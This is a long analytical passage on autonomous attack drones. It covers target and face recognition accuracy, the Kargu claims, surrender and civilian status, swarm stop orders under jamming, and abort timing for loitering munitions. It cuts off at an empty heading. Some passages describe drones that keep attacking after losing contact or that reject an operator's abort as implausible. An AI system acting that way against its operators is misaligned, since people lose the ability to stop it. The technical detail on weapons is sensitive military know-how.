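A Scaleout system carried out a live strike in January 2026, though the general press did not cover it until September. According to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a TechRadar article, a small BAE Systems drone called ALMA flew over a snow-covered Swedish test range and detected several objects. It ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. People had defined the mission and its limits, and one of them had pressed the button to start it. A pilot stood by throughout and did not intervene. *This NATO-backed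 drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) adds that the drone relied on a map drawn by a person.

The people involved therefore decided where the drone could attack, roughly what counted as valuable and when the search began, but they did not pick the vehicle. By the American definition, that makes the drone an autonomous weapon, regardless of what the standby pilot could have done. On a closed range, a map boundary is nearly enough to protect civilians, because there are none inside it. Around a village it would protect them much less. The boundary also depends on the drone's estimate of its own position. If jamming shifts that estimate by 300 metres, the area the drone can attack shifts by 300 metres too.

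A single strike on a range is weak evidence that the software can recognise targets. A more informative trial would have included a snowplough, a fire engine and a burnt-out hulk among the objects and repeated the flight many times. The drone also stayed connected throughout the exercise, so the pilot could presumably have intervened at any point. The test showed that the software could finish an attack without using the link, but not what the drone does after losing it. InternetUA notes that BAE's press release about the three-day event did not mention the strike. Scaleout's published account of its Karlskoga trial names a different drone, the Airolit S1, and different targets, so it doesn't confirm this strike.

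*The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, from the Institute for the Study of War, described drones that still needed an operator to identify a target, or to modify and retrain the software for new surroundings. The test shows that the first limitation no longer holds everywhere, but Scaleout's emphasis on constant retraining suggests that the second still does. In Ukraine, too, the choice of target is partly moving from the operator to the drone. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) reports that soldiers of the Khartiia brigade use Bumblebee drones, made by Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat, with software that helps pick out a particular target, lock onto it and complete the attack, with or without a pilot.

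### How a camera recognises a face

Recognizing a particular person's face is much harder for a small drone's camera than recognizing a tank, because a face profile is meant to fit only one person, while a tank profile fits any tank.

The software first has to find a face, which is object detection again, with "face" as the class. Phones do this every time they focus on someone. It then turns and scales the face to a standard position, and a neural network converts the result into a list of several hundred numbers, called a *template*. During training, developers give the network many pictures of each person, and the process adjusts it until pictures of the same person yield similar lists and pictures of different people yield dissimilar ones. To compare a new template **a** with a stored template **b**, many systems calculate the cosine of the angle between them:

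similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

A value near 1 means the two lists point in almost the same direction. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the software reports a match. As with vehicles, a stricter threshold produces fewer false matches but misses the wanted person more often.

Face recognition requires a usable picture of the face, and distance is the first obstacle. An adult face is about 16 centimetres wide. In an image from a high-definition camera, 1,920 pixels across with a 60-degree view, the face is about 27 pixels wide at 10 metres and fewer than three at 100 metres. With tenfold zoom, it is 27 pixels wide at 100 metres and nine at 300 metres. Common recognition networks take in a face 112 pixels wide. Software can enlarge a nine-pixel face to that size, but it can't recover the detail needed to tell two brothers apart, because the camera didn't capture it.

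Zoom makes motion blur worse. At 300 metres with that lens, each pixel covers nearly 2 centimetres, so turning the camera by one hundredth of a degree while the shutter is open blurs the face by about three pixels, a third of its width. Warm air rising from the ground bends the light and distorts the picture further.

The viewing angle also matters, because from above a camera mostly sees hair, a cap or a helmet. To look down at no more than 20 degrees, a drone flying at 50 metres has to stay about 146 metres from the person. At 100 metres up, the distance doubles to 292 metres. Coming closer at the same height gives more pixels but a steeper view. Flying lower gives more pixels and a shallower view, but exposes the drone to being seen, heard and perhaps shot at.

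### What BRIAR has achieved

The best public measurements come from BRIAR (Biometric Recognition and Identification at Altitude and Range), a US intelligence community research programme. According to *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), BRIAR aims to recognise people from 300 metres and beyond, through turbulent air, or from cameras on towers and drones angled down by more than 20 degrees. The survey adds that identifying people from aerial footage is very hard for humans too.

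*Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (2025) describes a BRIAR system that combines face, body shape and walk. It also reports results for the face component alone on 7,642 video tracks of 367 people, all from a set that includes faces. With the threshold set to allow one false match per 1,000 comparisons between different people, the face component confirmed 64.1 percent of true pairs.

The study also included an *open-set* search, the test that most resembles a hunt, in which the person on camera may not be on the list. The list held 184 of the people in the study and 490 others added as distractors. With the threshold set so that 1 percent of searches for unlisted people raised a false alarm, the software missed 49.9 percent of those who were listed. Restoring the images to reduce the effects of turbulence helped only a little, as the miss rate without restoration was 52.4 percent.

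A third result looks much better, with the right person among the software's 20 best candidates in 87.4 percent of cases. That may be very useful to an intelligence analyst who has time to check 20 photographs, but an armed drone needs a single match. The test also assumed that the right person was on the list being searched.

BRIAR mixes long-range ground cameras with elevated and airborne ones, so none of these scores comes from drone footage alone. A small, fast drone with a cheap camera might well do worse. Body shape and walk can help identify a person when the image of the face is poor, though a person's walk changes when they limp or carry a load.

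Newer work has not removed the difficulty. *GaitFace* (2026) tested four face-recognition systems, and all four did very well on high-quality pictures. On long-distance video, with up to 40 frames per person, the best true-match rate was only about 80 percent. The paper set the threshold to allow 1 percent false matches on a different, standard collection of pictures, so the false-match rate on the distant faces could be higher or lower. Even 1 percent would be far too high for a weapon searching a crowd. *TransFIRA+* (November 2026), funded in part by the same intelligence research agency, addresses the narrower problem of estimating whether a picture of a person is good enough to recognise anyone from. A drone with such a filter could decline to match a blur of nine pixels, so it would make fewer mistakes but would more often return no answer.

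### Why most matches can be wrong

Suppose a drone scans 10,000 passers-by for one wanted man. The software's false match rate is 1 in 10,000, so on average it wrongly matches one of them. Based on intelligence, there is a 10 percent chance that the man is among them, and if he is, the software has an 80 percent chance of recognising him. The expected number of true matches is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. About 7 percent of the expected matches (0.08 out of 1.08) are correct, so a drone that attacked on a match would attack the wrong person about 93 percent of the time.

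Nothing in the software has malfunctioned here. It is wrong about only one innocent person in 10,000, which sounds excellent, and a seller could truthfully advertise a 99.99 percent success rate at rejecting strangers. The trouble is that the drone meets so many strangers. If *p* is the chance that the wanted person is present, *r* the chance of recognising him, *N* the number of other people scanned and *f* the false match rate, then the share of matches that are right is

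*pr* / (*pr* + *Nf*)

If the crew were certain that the man was in the crowd, *p* would be 1 and the share of correct matches would rise to 44 percent, so most matches would still be wrong. If they instead searched a compound with 100 other people in it, with the original 10 percent chance that he was there, the expected false matches would fall to 0.01 and the share would rise to 89 percent, though one match in nine would still be a stranger. Narrowing the search would help more here than being certain of his presence, and neither would require better software. But a crew can only narrow a search if it knows where to look.

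The example also assumes better face recognition than the BRIAR system achieved. BRIAR recognised 64.1 percent of true pairs at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, and a stricter threshold could only lower that percentage. With BRIAR's measured rates, the same crowd and the same 10 percent chance, the formula gives an expected ten false matches and 0.064 true ones, so about one match in 157 would be correct.

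False match rates are also averages, often over pairs of people who look nothing like each other. In a wanted man's village, his brothers, his cousins and the many men of his age with similar beards are each more likely than a random stranger to trigger a false match.

### Has anyone seen Kargu recognise a face?

The Kargu is probably the drone most often credited with hunting individuals by face. In June 2020 Forbes reported that Turkey's armed forces would receive 500 of them, drawing on remarks by Murat İkinci, then chief executive of the manufacturer STM, to the Turkish newspaper Hürriyet. In Turkish Minute's retelling, İkinci said that the Kargu has facial recognition, "suggesting it can seek out specific individuals". The quoted words read as a journalist's inference from what he said. Army Recognition's *STM showcases rotary wing kamikaze drone KARGU at ADEX* repeats both claims as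 fact without attributing them to anyone.

The story is older than the Forbes article. Biometric Update's *Turkey adds autonomous facial recognition kamikaze drones to military portfolio* credits it to Daily Sabah, a Turkish newspaper. It traces back to Daily Sabah's *Domestically-developed kamikaze drones to join Turkish army’s inventory as of 2020* (12 September 2019), which also quotes İkinci. The same article says that 30 Kargus, each weighing about seven kilograms, will be able to destroy "an entire brigade and warship". That is a sales pitch, and the remark about faces deserves the same caution. Six publications carry the claim, but its only named source is the head of the company selling the drone.

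In STM's promotional videos, a human operator selects the target and starts the attack, and the drone carries out the dive. The company has not publicly demonstrated a Kargu choosing a target by itself, let alone picking one man out of a group by his face, and no published test gives the drone's false match rate.

The claim could still be true in a weak sense. "Facial recognition" may mean only that the software finds faces, or that it can match one at close range in good light, which is ordinary technology. STM advertises tenfold zoom, and if the camera resembles the one in the calculation above, a face would be about 90 pixels wide at 30 metres. But at 20 metres a second, the drone would be a second and a half from impact. BRIAR's researchers have been struggling to recognise a chosen person from far enough away to plan an attack, using far better data than anyone has published for the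 Kargu.

### Surrender, injury and civilian status

Even perfect recognition of people and objects would not provide everything a soldier has to know before firing. The law protects civilians who are not fighting, and fighters who have surrendered or are out of action because of wounds or sickness. None of these conditions has a fixed appearance. In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), the international lawyer Hitoshi Nasu examines these difficulties carefully, though he does not think such weapons need a ban.

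Nasu accepts that a machine could learn to recognise uniforms and insignia. In a civil war, though, members of an armed group may wear the same clothes as everybody else. A civilian who joins the fighting is a lawful target only while taking part, so he can be a target at noon and protected by evening without looking any different. Adding a weapon detector is of limited help, because a camera image doesn't show why someone is carrying a rifle. Nasu gives the example of a farmer who carries one to defend his land.

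Injury is no easier to recognize. A soldier lying still in a ditch may be aiming, asleep, unconscious or dead. A thermal camera will show a warm body unless he is dead, and internal wounds and illness may not be visible. A medic kneeling beside him would know within seconds, and an operator who had watched him fall might too. A classifier given one frame, or even one second of video, has no record of what happened before.

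Surrender sometimes produces a signal that a camera can detect. Nasu suggests that throwing down a weapon could be such a signal, especially for software that finds its targets by looking for weapons. But a wounded soldier may be unable to let go of his rifle, and another may raise his hands while his rifle hangs from its strap. Others wave a shirt or walk slowly towards the enemy. Developers would need many pictures of these behaviours, taken from above, at a distance and in bad light, but real surrenders are rare in footage compared with soldiers running, hiding and shooting.

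The threshold for recognizing surrender is also hard to set. If the software accepts faint signs, it will spare more people who mean to surrender, but enemy soldiers will soon learn which gesture makes a drone turn away and will use it while they go on fighting. If it requires clear signs, drones will kill people who tried to surrender in the wrong posture. An army under attack has a strong incentive to require clear signs.

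Nasu proposes protecting civilians by using the weapon only where commanders expect none and have taken every feasible precaution to make sure none are there. That could work for some trench lines and for ships at sea. It would not protect a soldier who surrenders inside the permitted area. UN investigators described Kargu-type weapons in Libya as hunting down retreating forces, and soldiers in retreat are especially likely to be wounded or ready to surrender.

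## Whether a stop order can reach every drone

When recognition software picks the wrong vehicle or misses a surrender, a person may still be able to call off the attack. With a single drone, that takes one working radio link. In a swarm, the order has to reach every drone that is attacking and every drone that might take over from one that stops. The difficulty depends partly on how the drones divide the work.

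### How a swarm shares out its targets

In a centralised swarm, one computer collects the drones' reports and gives each drone its task. STM, which makes the Kargu, explains on its web page *Swarm Technologies* that such a swarm stops working if the enemy destroys that computer. The company chose a decentralised design for the Kargu, in which the drones exchange reports and each works out its own task, because the swarm can then keep going after losing some of its members.

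When one Kargu's software detects a possible target, the drone sends the details to all the others. The system also alerts the operator, so the operator doesn't have to watch every video feed. The drones then have to divide the targets among themselves. STM doesn't publish its method, but many swarms use a kind of auction. Suppose three drones have found two trucks. Each drone calculates a bid for each truck, for instance from its distance, and sends its bids to the others. Each keeps a table of the best bids and attacks a truck only if its own bid is the best in the table. If a bid gets lost, the tables differ, and two drones may attack the same truck and leave the other alone. According to *CC-OPI* (2026), a paper on assigning tasks in drone swarms, designers moved to auctions partly to avoid a single point of failure, but the results get much worse when too few messages arrive.

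Lott and Honary (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, simulated four robots dividing up ten targets. One auction method settled on a stable plan in 98 of 100 runs when every message arrived, but in only 9 when the network dropped half the messages at random. Two other methods still succeeded every time. One of them needed no messages at this stage because every robot started with the same list of targets and positions and could calculate the same plan by itself.

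A military buyer would like that kind of robustness, but it doesn't help with a stop order, because an abort is new information that a drone can't calculate from what it already has. Lott and Honary also tested a situation closer to an abort, in which robots already on the move depended on messages to learn that a teammate had dealt with a target. When messages were lost, even the best method sent robots to finished targets more than once per mission on average. An attack drone that missed the message cancelling its target would presumably still attack it.

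Some designers assign tasks centrally for the sake of control. The American arms company Northrop Grumman built a research swarm called RISE for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and in November 2021 one person used it to command 174 air and ground vehicles with simulated weapons. The vehicles bid for tasks, but a central computer picks the winners. Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023), in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, explain that this makes it clear which vehicle will take which task and reduces network traffic. An operator who wants to spare one truck can look up which vehicle is assigned to attack it and stop that vehicle. In a decentralised swarm, the assignment may change after the operator looks but before the order arrives.

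### STM's trials with six and twenty drones

STM's swarm can also split into sub-swarms to attack several targets, either by fixed rules or with AI software. STM (2025) released a video of this in July 2025. Six Kargus took off together, flew in formation and detected a mock enemy vehicle and mock soldiers. Three with anti-personnel warheads dived at the soldiers, and three with armour-piercing warheads attacked the vehicle. The company describes the split as automatic and doesn't mention an operator.

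In January 2026 STM moved on to live explosives at a range near Ankara, as it reports in *Swarm UAVs Score Direct Hits in Live Ammunition Test* (2026). Twenty Kargus flew to the area under one operator, divided themselves among three targets and attacked simultaneously "upon a single operator command". This is STM's clearest statement about authorisation. It means that a person started the attack, but a single command covered three targets and 20 warheads. STM doesn't explain what the operator could see at that moment, or whether a second command could have called the drones off.

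On 20 May 2026, 20 Kargus under one operator carried out a night attack during EFES-2026, a large Turkish military exercise. According to STM (2026), the drones detected and classified targets and coordinated their attack autonomously. STM's general manager, Özgür Güleryüz, praised the "fully autonomous destruction of targets". This time the company doesn't mention a command to attack. The omission is only weak evidence that the operator's role had shrunk since January, because STM also calls the targets "designated", which suggests that people had picked them beforehand. The claim of full autonomy also comes from an executive celebrating a success. A buyer still can't tell whether the operator confirmed the attack, held a veto or only launched the drones.

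The defence news site TurDef, in *Single-drone era ends as STM tests live swarm strike*, called the January arrangement "man-on-the-loop", meaning that a human does not have to approve each strike. STM has disclosed so little that TurDef presents much of its account as what one would expect from such a swarm.

STM advertises an abort function for the single Kargu but mentions none in its accounts of the swarm. It does list "dynamic mission updates" and the detachment of drones from the swarm in real time, so an operator can evidently send some orders after launch. The 15 countries that STM counts as Kargu users must ask whether one of those orders stops all 20 drones and how the operator would know it had worked. Other armies will face the same questions. *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany* (Singsit, 2026) reports a live-fire demonstration in November that included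 coordinated drone strikes.

### From the operator's radio to the last drone

Suppose the operator of such a swarm notices that one of the three targets is a bus, and presses abort. The ground radio transmits the order. A drone within range receives it, checks that it is genuine and relays it to drones out of range. On each drone, the radio passes the order to the computer that runs the mission, which must make the autopilot turn the drone away. The drone then sends an acknowledgement back along the same route. The order can fail at any of these steps.

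Northrop Grumman's engineers first connected every vehicle to fixed Wi-Fi access points, which left large dead zones among the concrete buildings of the training ranges. They then switched to a *mesh network*, in which any vehicle can pass on messages for the others. But with more than a few tens of vehicles, so many radios transmitted at once that lost messages and repeat transmissions made the network practically unusable. The engineers eventually wrote their own messaging software.

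That software numbers the important messages. A vehicle that receives messages 7 and 9 requests message 8 again. This saves airtime because vehicles reply only when something is missing. However, a vehicle that is completely cut off cannot detect that it has missed a message, so it never requests one. For an abort, the operator needs each drone to confirm that it received the order. RISE offers a partial substitute, as every vehicle regularly transmits its status, including its current task. The operator's screen shows a vehicle as out of contact after seven seconds without such a message. An attack drone flying at 20 metres a second covers 140 metres in that time.

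The operator also can't tell from a missing reply whether a drone received the order. If orders and replies each get through 95 percent of the time, the operator hears back from a given drone about 90 percent of the time. Of the drones that don't reply, about half (0.95 × 0.05 / (1 − 0.95²) ≈ 0.49) have received the order, but their replies were lost. The operator can tell them from the drones that are still attacking only by watching which ones turn away.

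RISE also had an emergency channel, separate from the mesh network, that made all its aircraft land and disarm at once. A separate channel helps protect against software faults and heavy traffic in the mesh, but it is less useful against jamming if both use the same frequencies. In RISE, both used the 2.4 GHz band, although some of the mesh radios also had a second band.

### The arithmetic of a stop order

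If each drone receives the order with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all *n* drones receive it with probability *pⁿ*.

| Chance that a given drone receives the order | All 5 of 5 receive it | All 20 of 20 receive it | Average number that miss it, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 2 |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 1 |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 0.2 |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 0.02 |

If each drone's link works 95 percent of the time, a stop order sent to 20 drones will leave at least one still attacking nearly two times in three. A seller who quotes the reliability of "the link" is probably quoting the first column, but the safety of people near the target depends on the figure in the third.

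Repeating the stop order helps less when radio losses come in runs, as they often do, because the hill or interference that blocked the first message is still there for the second. If losses were independent, sending the order three times would raise each drone's chance of receiving it from 95 to 99.99 percent, and all 20 would receive it about 99.8 percent of the time. But in one of Lott and Honary's settings, the network lost a quarter of all messages on average, and after one loss the next message also failed 85 percent of the time. Five attempts in a row would then all fail about 13 percent of the time (0.25 × 0.85⁴), compared with about 0.1 percent for independent losses at the same average rate.

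### Jamming

A jammer transmits on the frequencies the drones use and drowns out the signals meant for them. It affects every receiver in range, so it can cut off a whole group of drones at once and keep them cut off.

When drones miss orders together, the system can look more reliable than it is. If each of 20 drones has a 95 percent chance of receiving a stop order and they miss orders independently, the whole swarm stops 36 percent of the time. If a jammer instead blocks all 20 drones five percent of the time and none of them otherwise, the whole swarm stops 95 percent of the time. But each failure then leaves all 20 drones attacking, and repeating the order doesn't help while the jammer is on. Enemies also jam where and when they expect an attack, so a link could work well for a year on a test range without jamming and then fail during most real attacks.

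Jamming is also a main reason for putting autonomy on the drone. Militarnyi counts the ability to operate through electronic warfare among the tests of a real swarm. In *Contingency Model-based Control (CMC) for Communicationless Cooperative Collision Avoidance in Robot Swarms*, Schildbach (2025) cites jamming and the unreliability of radio links as reasons to design robots that avoid one another without exchanging messages. Applying the same reasoning to the whole attack produces a weapon that can complete its attack when the link is down and nobody can stop it. As the drone flies toward the target, the operator's signal weakens and any jammer protecting the target gets closer, so the link is often worst during the last stretch of the attack, when an abort is most urgent.

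A stop order can sometimes get through interference that has already ruined live video, because the order takes a few bytes while the video takes millions of bits a second. A reviewer should therefore ask for separate test results for stop orders and live video. STM's list of features includes an anti-jam antenna and a way of flying without satellite signals, but STM presents both as aids to navigation, so the list is little help in judging whether a stop order would get through. A drone built without a command antenna can't receive a stop order in any conditions.

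Jamming can also harm the people it is meant to protect. Defenders who jam signals to save their tanks may block the attacker's stop order that would have spared an ambulance parked beside the tanks.

### A cut-off drone with old orders

A swarm that can survive the loss of any member has to carry on when one stops transmitting. The other drones detect the same loss of signal whether the enemy has shot that drone down or a hill has blocked its transmission. *Facultative Swarming* (Zhou and Hunt, 2026) describes robot teams that follow a central planner while communication is good and coordinate among themselves when it isn't. A group that moves out of radio range can't receive commands, so it continues its task until it regains contact. This is sensible for robots searching a collapsed building, but attack drones that did the same would keep acting on their last orders even if those orders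 had since become wrong.

TurDef expects swarms like STM's to continue with their last mission settings after losing contact, rather than abort. The site infers this from the type of design, and STM has not disclosed the limits of the behaviour. A machine can also keep going by accident. *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (2024) describes a much simpler robot that, in early tests, went out of range just before it would have received a stop command. Its motor controller kept executing the previous message. Designers can instead program a machine to abort when it loses contact, though this creates other difficulties for an armed drone.

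A stop order that reaches only part of the swarm may also change what the other drones do. Suppose 17 of 20 drones receive the abort and turn away, while three behind a ridge do not. If their software treats the 17 as destroyed, the three may divide up the abandoned targets and attack the ones it ranks highest. If the software has mistaken a bus for a missile launcher, one of them may attack the bus, even though none of the three was heading for it before. Zhou and Hunt call the period in which some robots have switched modes and others have not a "window of vulnerability", and they list limiting it as an open problem. Their simulations cover only switches forced by a shortage of computing power, so they provide no evidence about jamming.

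A drone might also receive the order and reject it. Zhou and Hunt suggest that robots should be able to detect suspicious commands, reject the central controller and rely on agreement among themselves. Attack drones need some protection against forged orders, because an enemy who could fake an abort could stop any attack. But a genuine abort is also unexpected and contradicts the mission, so software that judges commands by how well they fit the plan would be most likely to reject the order the operator most needs it to obey. Checking who sent an order is much safer than checking whether it seems plausible.

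### An order that stops inside the weapon

An American test of networked bombs shows how a command can fail even when the radios work. On 15 December 2020, in the Golden Horde programme, an F-16 released two bombs that could exchange data and choose between targets under rules loaded by a mission planner. According to the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), the bombs quickly established contact with each other and detected a satellite-navigation jammer. Applying the rules, they correctly determined that the jammer was not the most important target and together identified two more important ones. But someone had loaded the wrong software, so the new guidance commands never reached the navigation system, and both bombs flew to a preset fallback point.

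The laboratory's commander, Heather Pringle, explained that the flight software could not accept updates from the onboard processor, so "the flight never changed". *US Air Force’s ‘Golden Horde’ swarming munitions program to get second chance* (Defense News, 2021) reports that the test still met nine of its 13 objectives. Janes reports that a second test, with four bombs, hit several targets and showed that engineers had fixed the fault.

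An abort has to pass through the same connection between the mission computer and the steering computer, although nobody was trying to stop these bombs. If the mission computer had sent an acknowledgement, it would have confirmed a change of course that never happened. An acknowledgement is therefore more useful when it reports what the drone is doing, such as its new heading, than when it only confirms receipt. Because a wrong software load caused the failure, a reviewer can learn little from a successful abort test if the drone's software has changed since.

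### Orders that come too soon

Even an order that reaches every robot can make a swarm behave worse if it comes too soon after the previous one. Researchers call this *neglect benevolence*, meaning that it can help to leave a swarm alone until it has settled. In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012), 21 people steered 40 simulated robots around a field in search of targets. After each order to change direction, the robots set off on slightly different courses and gradually corrected them by averaging with their neighbours, so every new order brought the errors back.

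Frequent orders gave people more control over direction, but their swarms held together less well. When the researchers added a ten-second delay each way, people gave about 18 orders per run instead of 28, and their swarms stayed better connected. However, they also found fewer targets, about 17 instead of 20. Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues later proved in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (2014) that the effect exists for a class of mathematical models, and gave a method for calculating the best time to give an order. The method is complex, and the survey *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018) suggests a rougher estimate based on the time since the last order and how well the swarm is holding together.

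None of this is a reason to delay an abort. The trouble in the experiment came from steering orders, which the robots could carry out well only after agreeing on a direction with their neighbours. The "stop" command only made each robot switch off its motors.

A drone in the air can't do that, so it matters what the abort order tells each drone to do. If aborting means regrouping and flying home in formation, an operator who sends "abort", "resume" and "abort" again within a few seconds could leave drones following different orders and scatter the swarm. This is less likely if each drone can break off on its own and regroup later. Nagavalli and colleagues also propose automated aids to help operators time their orders. If such an aid holds orders back until the swarm has settled, the abort button has to bypass it.

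## Whether there is time to stop an attack

A stop order that gets through the jamming can still arrive too late. If the maker supplies the figures, a reviewer can calculate whether it would. Dividing the distance left at the commit point by the closing speed gives the time until impact. Within that time, the video must reach the operator, the operator must notice the problem, decide and give the order, the order must reach the drone, and the drone must turn away.

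The example below uses the 200 metres that the drones crossed in Auterion's Maryland demonstration. Everything else in it is assumed and does not describe Auterion's drones.

| | At 25 m/s | At 40 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time from commit point to impact | 8.0 s | 5.0 s |
| Video reaches the operator | 0.15 s | 0.15 s |
| Operator notices and decides | 3.0 s | 3.0 s |
| Operator gives the order | 1.0 s | 1.0 s |
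| Order reaches the drone | 0.15 s | 0.15 s |
| Drone turns away | 1.0 s | 1.0 s |
| **Time left over** | **2.7 s** | **−0.3 s** |

At 25 metres a second (90 km/h), the operator has 2.7 seconds to spare. At 40 metres a second, the abort order comes 0.3 seconds too late, even if the problem is visible from the moment the drone commits to the attack.

Often there won't be time to stop an attack. If a cyclist rides into view two seconds after the commit point, the operator of the slower drone can still save her. If she appears three seconds after it, the abort fails, although the drone is still 125 metres away. The last abort point in this example is 1.15 seconds before impact, when the drone is 29 metres from the target. A maker could truthfully advertise an abort that works until about a second before impact, but the operator would need to see the cyclist more than five seconds before impact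 to use it.

The three seconds allowed for noticing and deciding is the least certain figure in the table. An operator watching several screens may well need 5.7 seconds, which would leave no spare time even at the lower speed.

One second may also be too little time for a drone to turn away. A drone that accelerates sideways at *a* shifts by ½*at*² in time *t*, which at the acceleration of gravity is about 5 metres in the first second. That is enough to miss a van, but the drone could still kill people beside the van if it exploded on hitting the ground. Shifting by 20 metres takes two seconds, which reduces the spare time to 1.7 seconds.

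A designer can gain time by making the drone commit farther from the target. At 400 metres and 25 metres a second, the operator would have 10.7 seconds to spare. But the target would be half as large on the screen at that point, and passers-by would have twice as long to move into the drone's path. Flying more slowly also helps, but it gives the defenders longer to shoot. Rafael's Spike Firefly, a small Israeli rotor drone, dives at about 70 km/h, so it would take just over ten seconds to cover the 200 metres.

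### Five drones to stop

Suppose five drones commit together at 200 metres, and the operator has to select and stop them one by one, at a second each. At 25 metres a second, the drones take 8 seconds to cover the distance. The operator can stop the first after 5.3 seconds and the third after 7.3, but is 0.3 seconds too late for the fourth and 1.3 seconds too late for the fifth. At 40 metres a second, the drones take only 5 seconds, so the operator can't stop any of them.

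The number of drones the operator can stop depends on when they arrive. If they come in one second apart, then to stop the fifth the operator has 12 seconds from the moment the first one commits, and can stop all five by starting with the nearest. In a simultaneous attack, such as STM's test with 20 Kargus, the operator doesn't get that extra time. Under the same assumptions and without a group command, the operator could stop three of the 20.

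A single stop-all command takes 5.3 seconds for any number of drones, plus a little for each relay in the network. It would stop all five with 2.7 seconds to spare at the lower speed, but would be too late at the higher one. It also cancels attacks that nobody objects to. An operator who sees a bus beside one of three targets has to give up all three attacks, and so may hesitate.

A useful compromise would be to cancel by target, so that one order calls off every drone assigned to the target beside the bus. Selecting the target might take another second, but the slower drones leave time for that. Hesitation should also matter less if the drones can resume the attack after an abort, because a mistaken abort would then use up some battery power and perhaps lose the element of surprise, but would not waste the weapon.

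### The Switchblade and the Harop

The American manufacturer AeroVironment sells Switchblade munitions that let the operator abort an attack, which it calls a "wave-off", and resume it on command, which it calls a "recommit". ASDNews' *AeroVironment Introduces Family of Loitering Missile Systems* (2020) reports the company's claim that operators can cancel an attack "within seconds of impact".

The last moment at which an operator can abort is harder to establish. Hot Air's *NBC* (2021), an American political site's summary of an NBC News report, says that operators can wave off the small Switchblade 300 up to two seconds before it detonates. Another published figure is four seconds, and the *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles* says only "a few". Even with the two-second limit, the time the example allows for the video, the decision and pressing the button means that a passer-by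 must come into view more than six seconds before impact for the operator to abort in time. At the attack speed Hot Air reports, 70 miles an hour, the munition is then about 190 metres away.

AeroVironment publishes figures for the larger Switchblade 600 that can replace some of the assumptions. The datasheet *Switchblade 600 Block 2* (2025) gives a sprint speed of 185 km/h, or 51 metres a second, and an operating altitude of 198 metres. It lists the wave-off but doesn't state how late the operator can use it. Earlier versions required the operator to give up control at the final dive. That could mean giving up only the steering and keeping the wave-off, so a buyer has to ask AeroVironment whether the wave-off still works during the dive.

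The angle of the dive then makes a large difference, because a steep dive is shorter and harder to pull out of. An aircraft pulls out of a dive along part of a circle of radius *r* = *v*²/*a*, where *v* is its speed and *a* is the acceleration of the turn. If the munition can turn at twice the acceleration of gravity, the radius is about 135 metres. The munition loses a height of *r*(1 − cos *γ*) as it levels off from a dive at angle *γ*. The figures in the table are for an assumed straight dive from 198 metres at sprint speed, with the link and the operator together taking 4.3 seconds, as in the first example.

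| Dive angle | Time to impact | Pull-out must begin | Time left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 7.7 s | 0.7 s before impact | 2.7 s |
| 45° | 5.4 s | 1.1 s before impact | 0.1 s |
| 90° | 3.9 s | 2.6 s before impact | −3.1 s |

These estimates rest on two published numbers and a guessed turning ability. The real munition might dive faster or turn more tightly, and it could miss its target without levelling off completely. Still, an operator who could easily stop a shallow attack might have no chance of stopping a vertical one. A reviewer should therefore ask for abort tests at the steepest angle the manual allows.

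IAI's *HAROP* (2025), the manufacturer's brochure, says the Harop, an Israeli loitering munition, can attack from any direction "at a shallow or steep dive" and that operators can abort the attack if required. It does not say how late they can do so. AIN (2009), an aviation news service, reported that an aborted Harop can return to loitering and that a near-vertical dive is especially useful for pinpoint attacks in cities. A steep dive is also harder for defenders to intercept. But bystanders are more likely to appear suddenly in a city than in open country, and a vertical dive gives the operator the least time to react.

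In a statement that Janes quoted, IAI said operators of the smaller Mini Harpy can stop the attack "at any stage". This can't be literally true, because a munition one metre from a roof has no room to turn. IAI may mean any stage at which stopping is physically possible, and a buyer needs to know that limit, in seconds before impact, for each type of dive.

### Steering a bomb off its target

Air forces faced the same problem well before small attack drones became common. Their crews sometimes steer a laser-guided weapon away from its target after release, a practice known as *shift cold*. As with the laser-guided Brimstone, whoever controls the laser can move the spot to an empty field and the weapon will follow. The lawyers Mike Schmitt and Matthew King explain in Just Security that this works mainly with laser-guided bombs, some rockets and the Hellfire missile. A satellite-guided bomb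 typically can't be redirected, because its crew programs the point of impact before release.

Estimated flight times for fire-and-forget weapons range from under 30 seconds to over a minute. A longer flight gives the crew more time to react, but it also leaves more time for civilians to enter the target area. The same is true of a drone that commits to its target from farther away.

The crew also needs time to steer a heavy weapon far enough from the target. If a bomb can accelerate sideways at half the acceleration of gravity, moving its point of impact by 20 metres takes about three seconds and moving it by 200 metres takes about nine. A 2,000-pound bomb has to be moved farther than a Hellfire, which often carries a warhead of under 20 pounds, so the crew must decide much earlier. According to Just Security, missiles are also generally more agile than bombs.

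A diverted weapon still has to come down somewhere. Planners can sometimes choose a safe spot beforehand, but in a hurried attack the crew may have to find one while the weapon is falling. They need clear live video, some idea of who is at the new point of impact, and enough knowledge of the target's value to judge whether sparing the bystanders is worth losing the strike.

American doctrine is wary of aborting an attack after launch. A joint manual on close air support, which Just Security quotes, calls this "a procedure of last resort" for "rare cases" and says planners should not present it to decision makers as an option for reducing harm to civilians. The manual gives two reasons: very little time is available, and the results are unpredictable.

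A munition that can climb away and circle avoids much of the second difficulty, because its operator doesn't need to find an empty field within seconds. But the operator still has little time to call off the attack. An army that relies on the wave-off when judging whether an attack near civilians is acceptable would be making the mistake the manual warns air planners against.

### When civilians appeared

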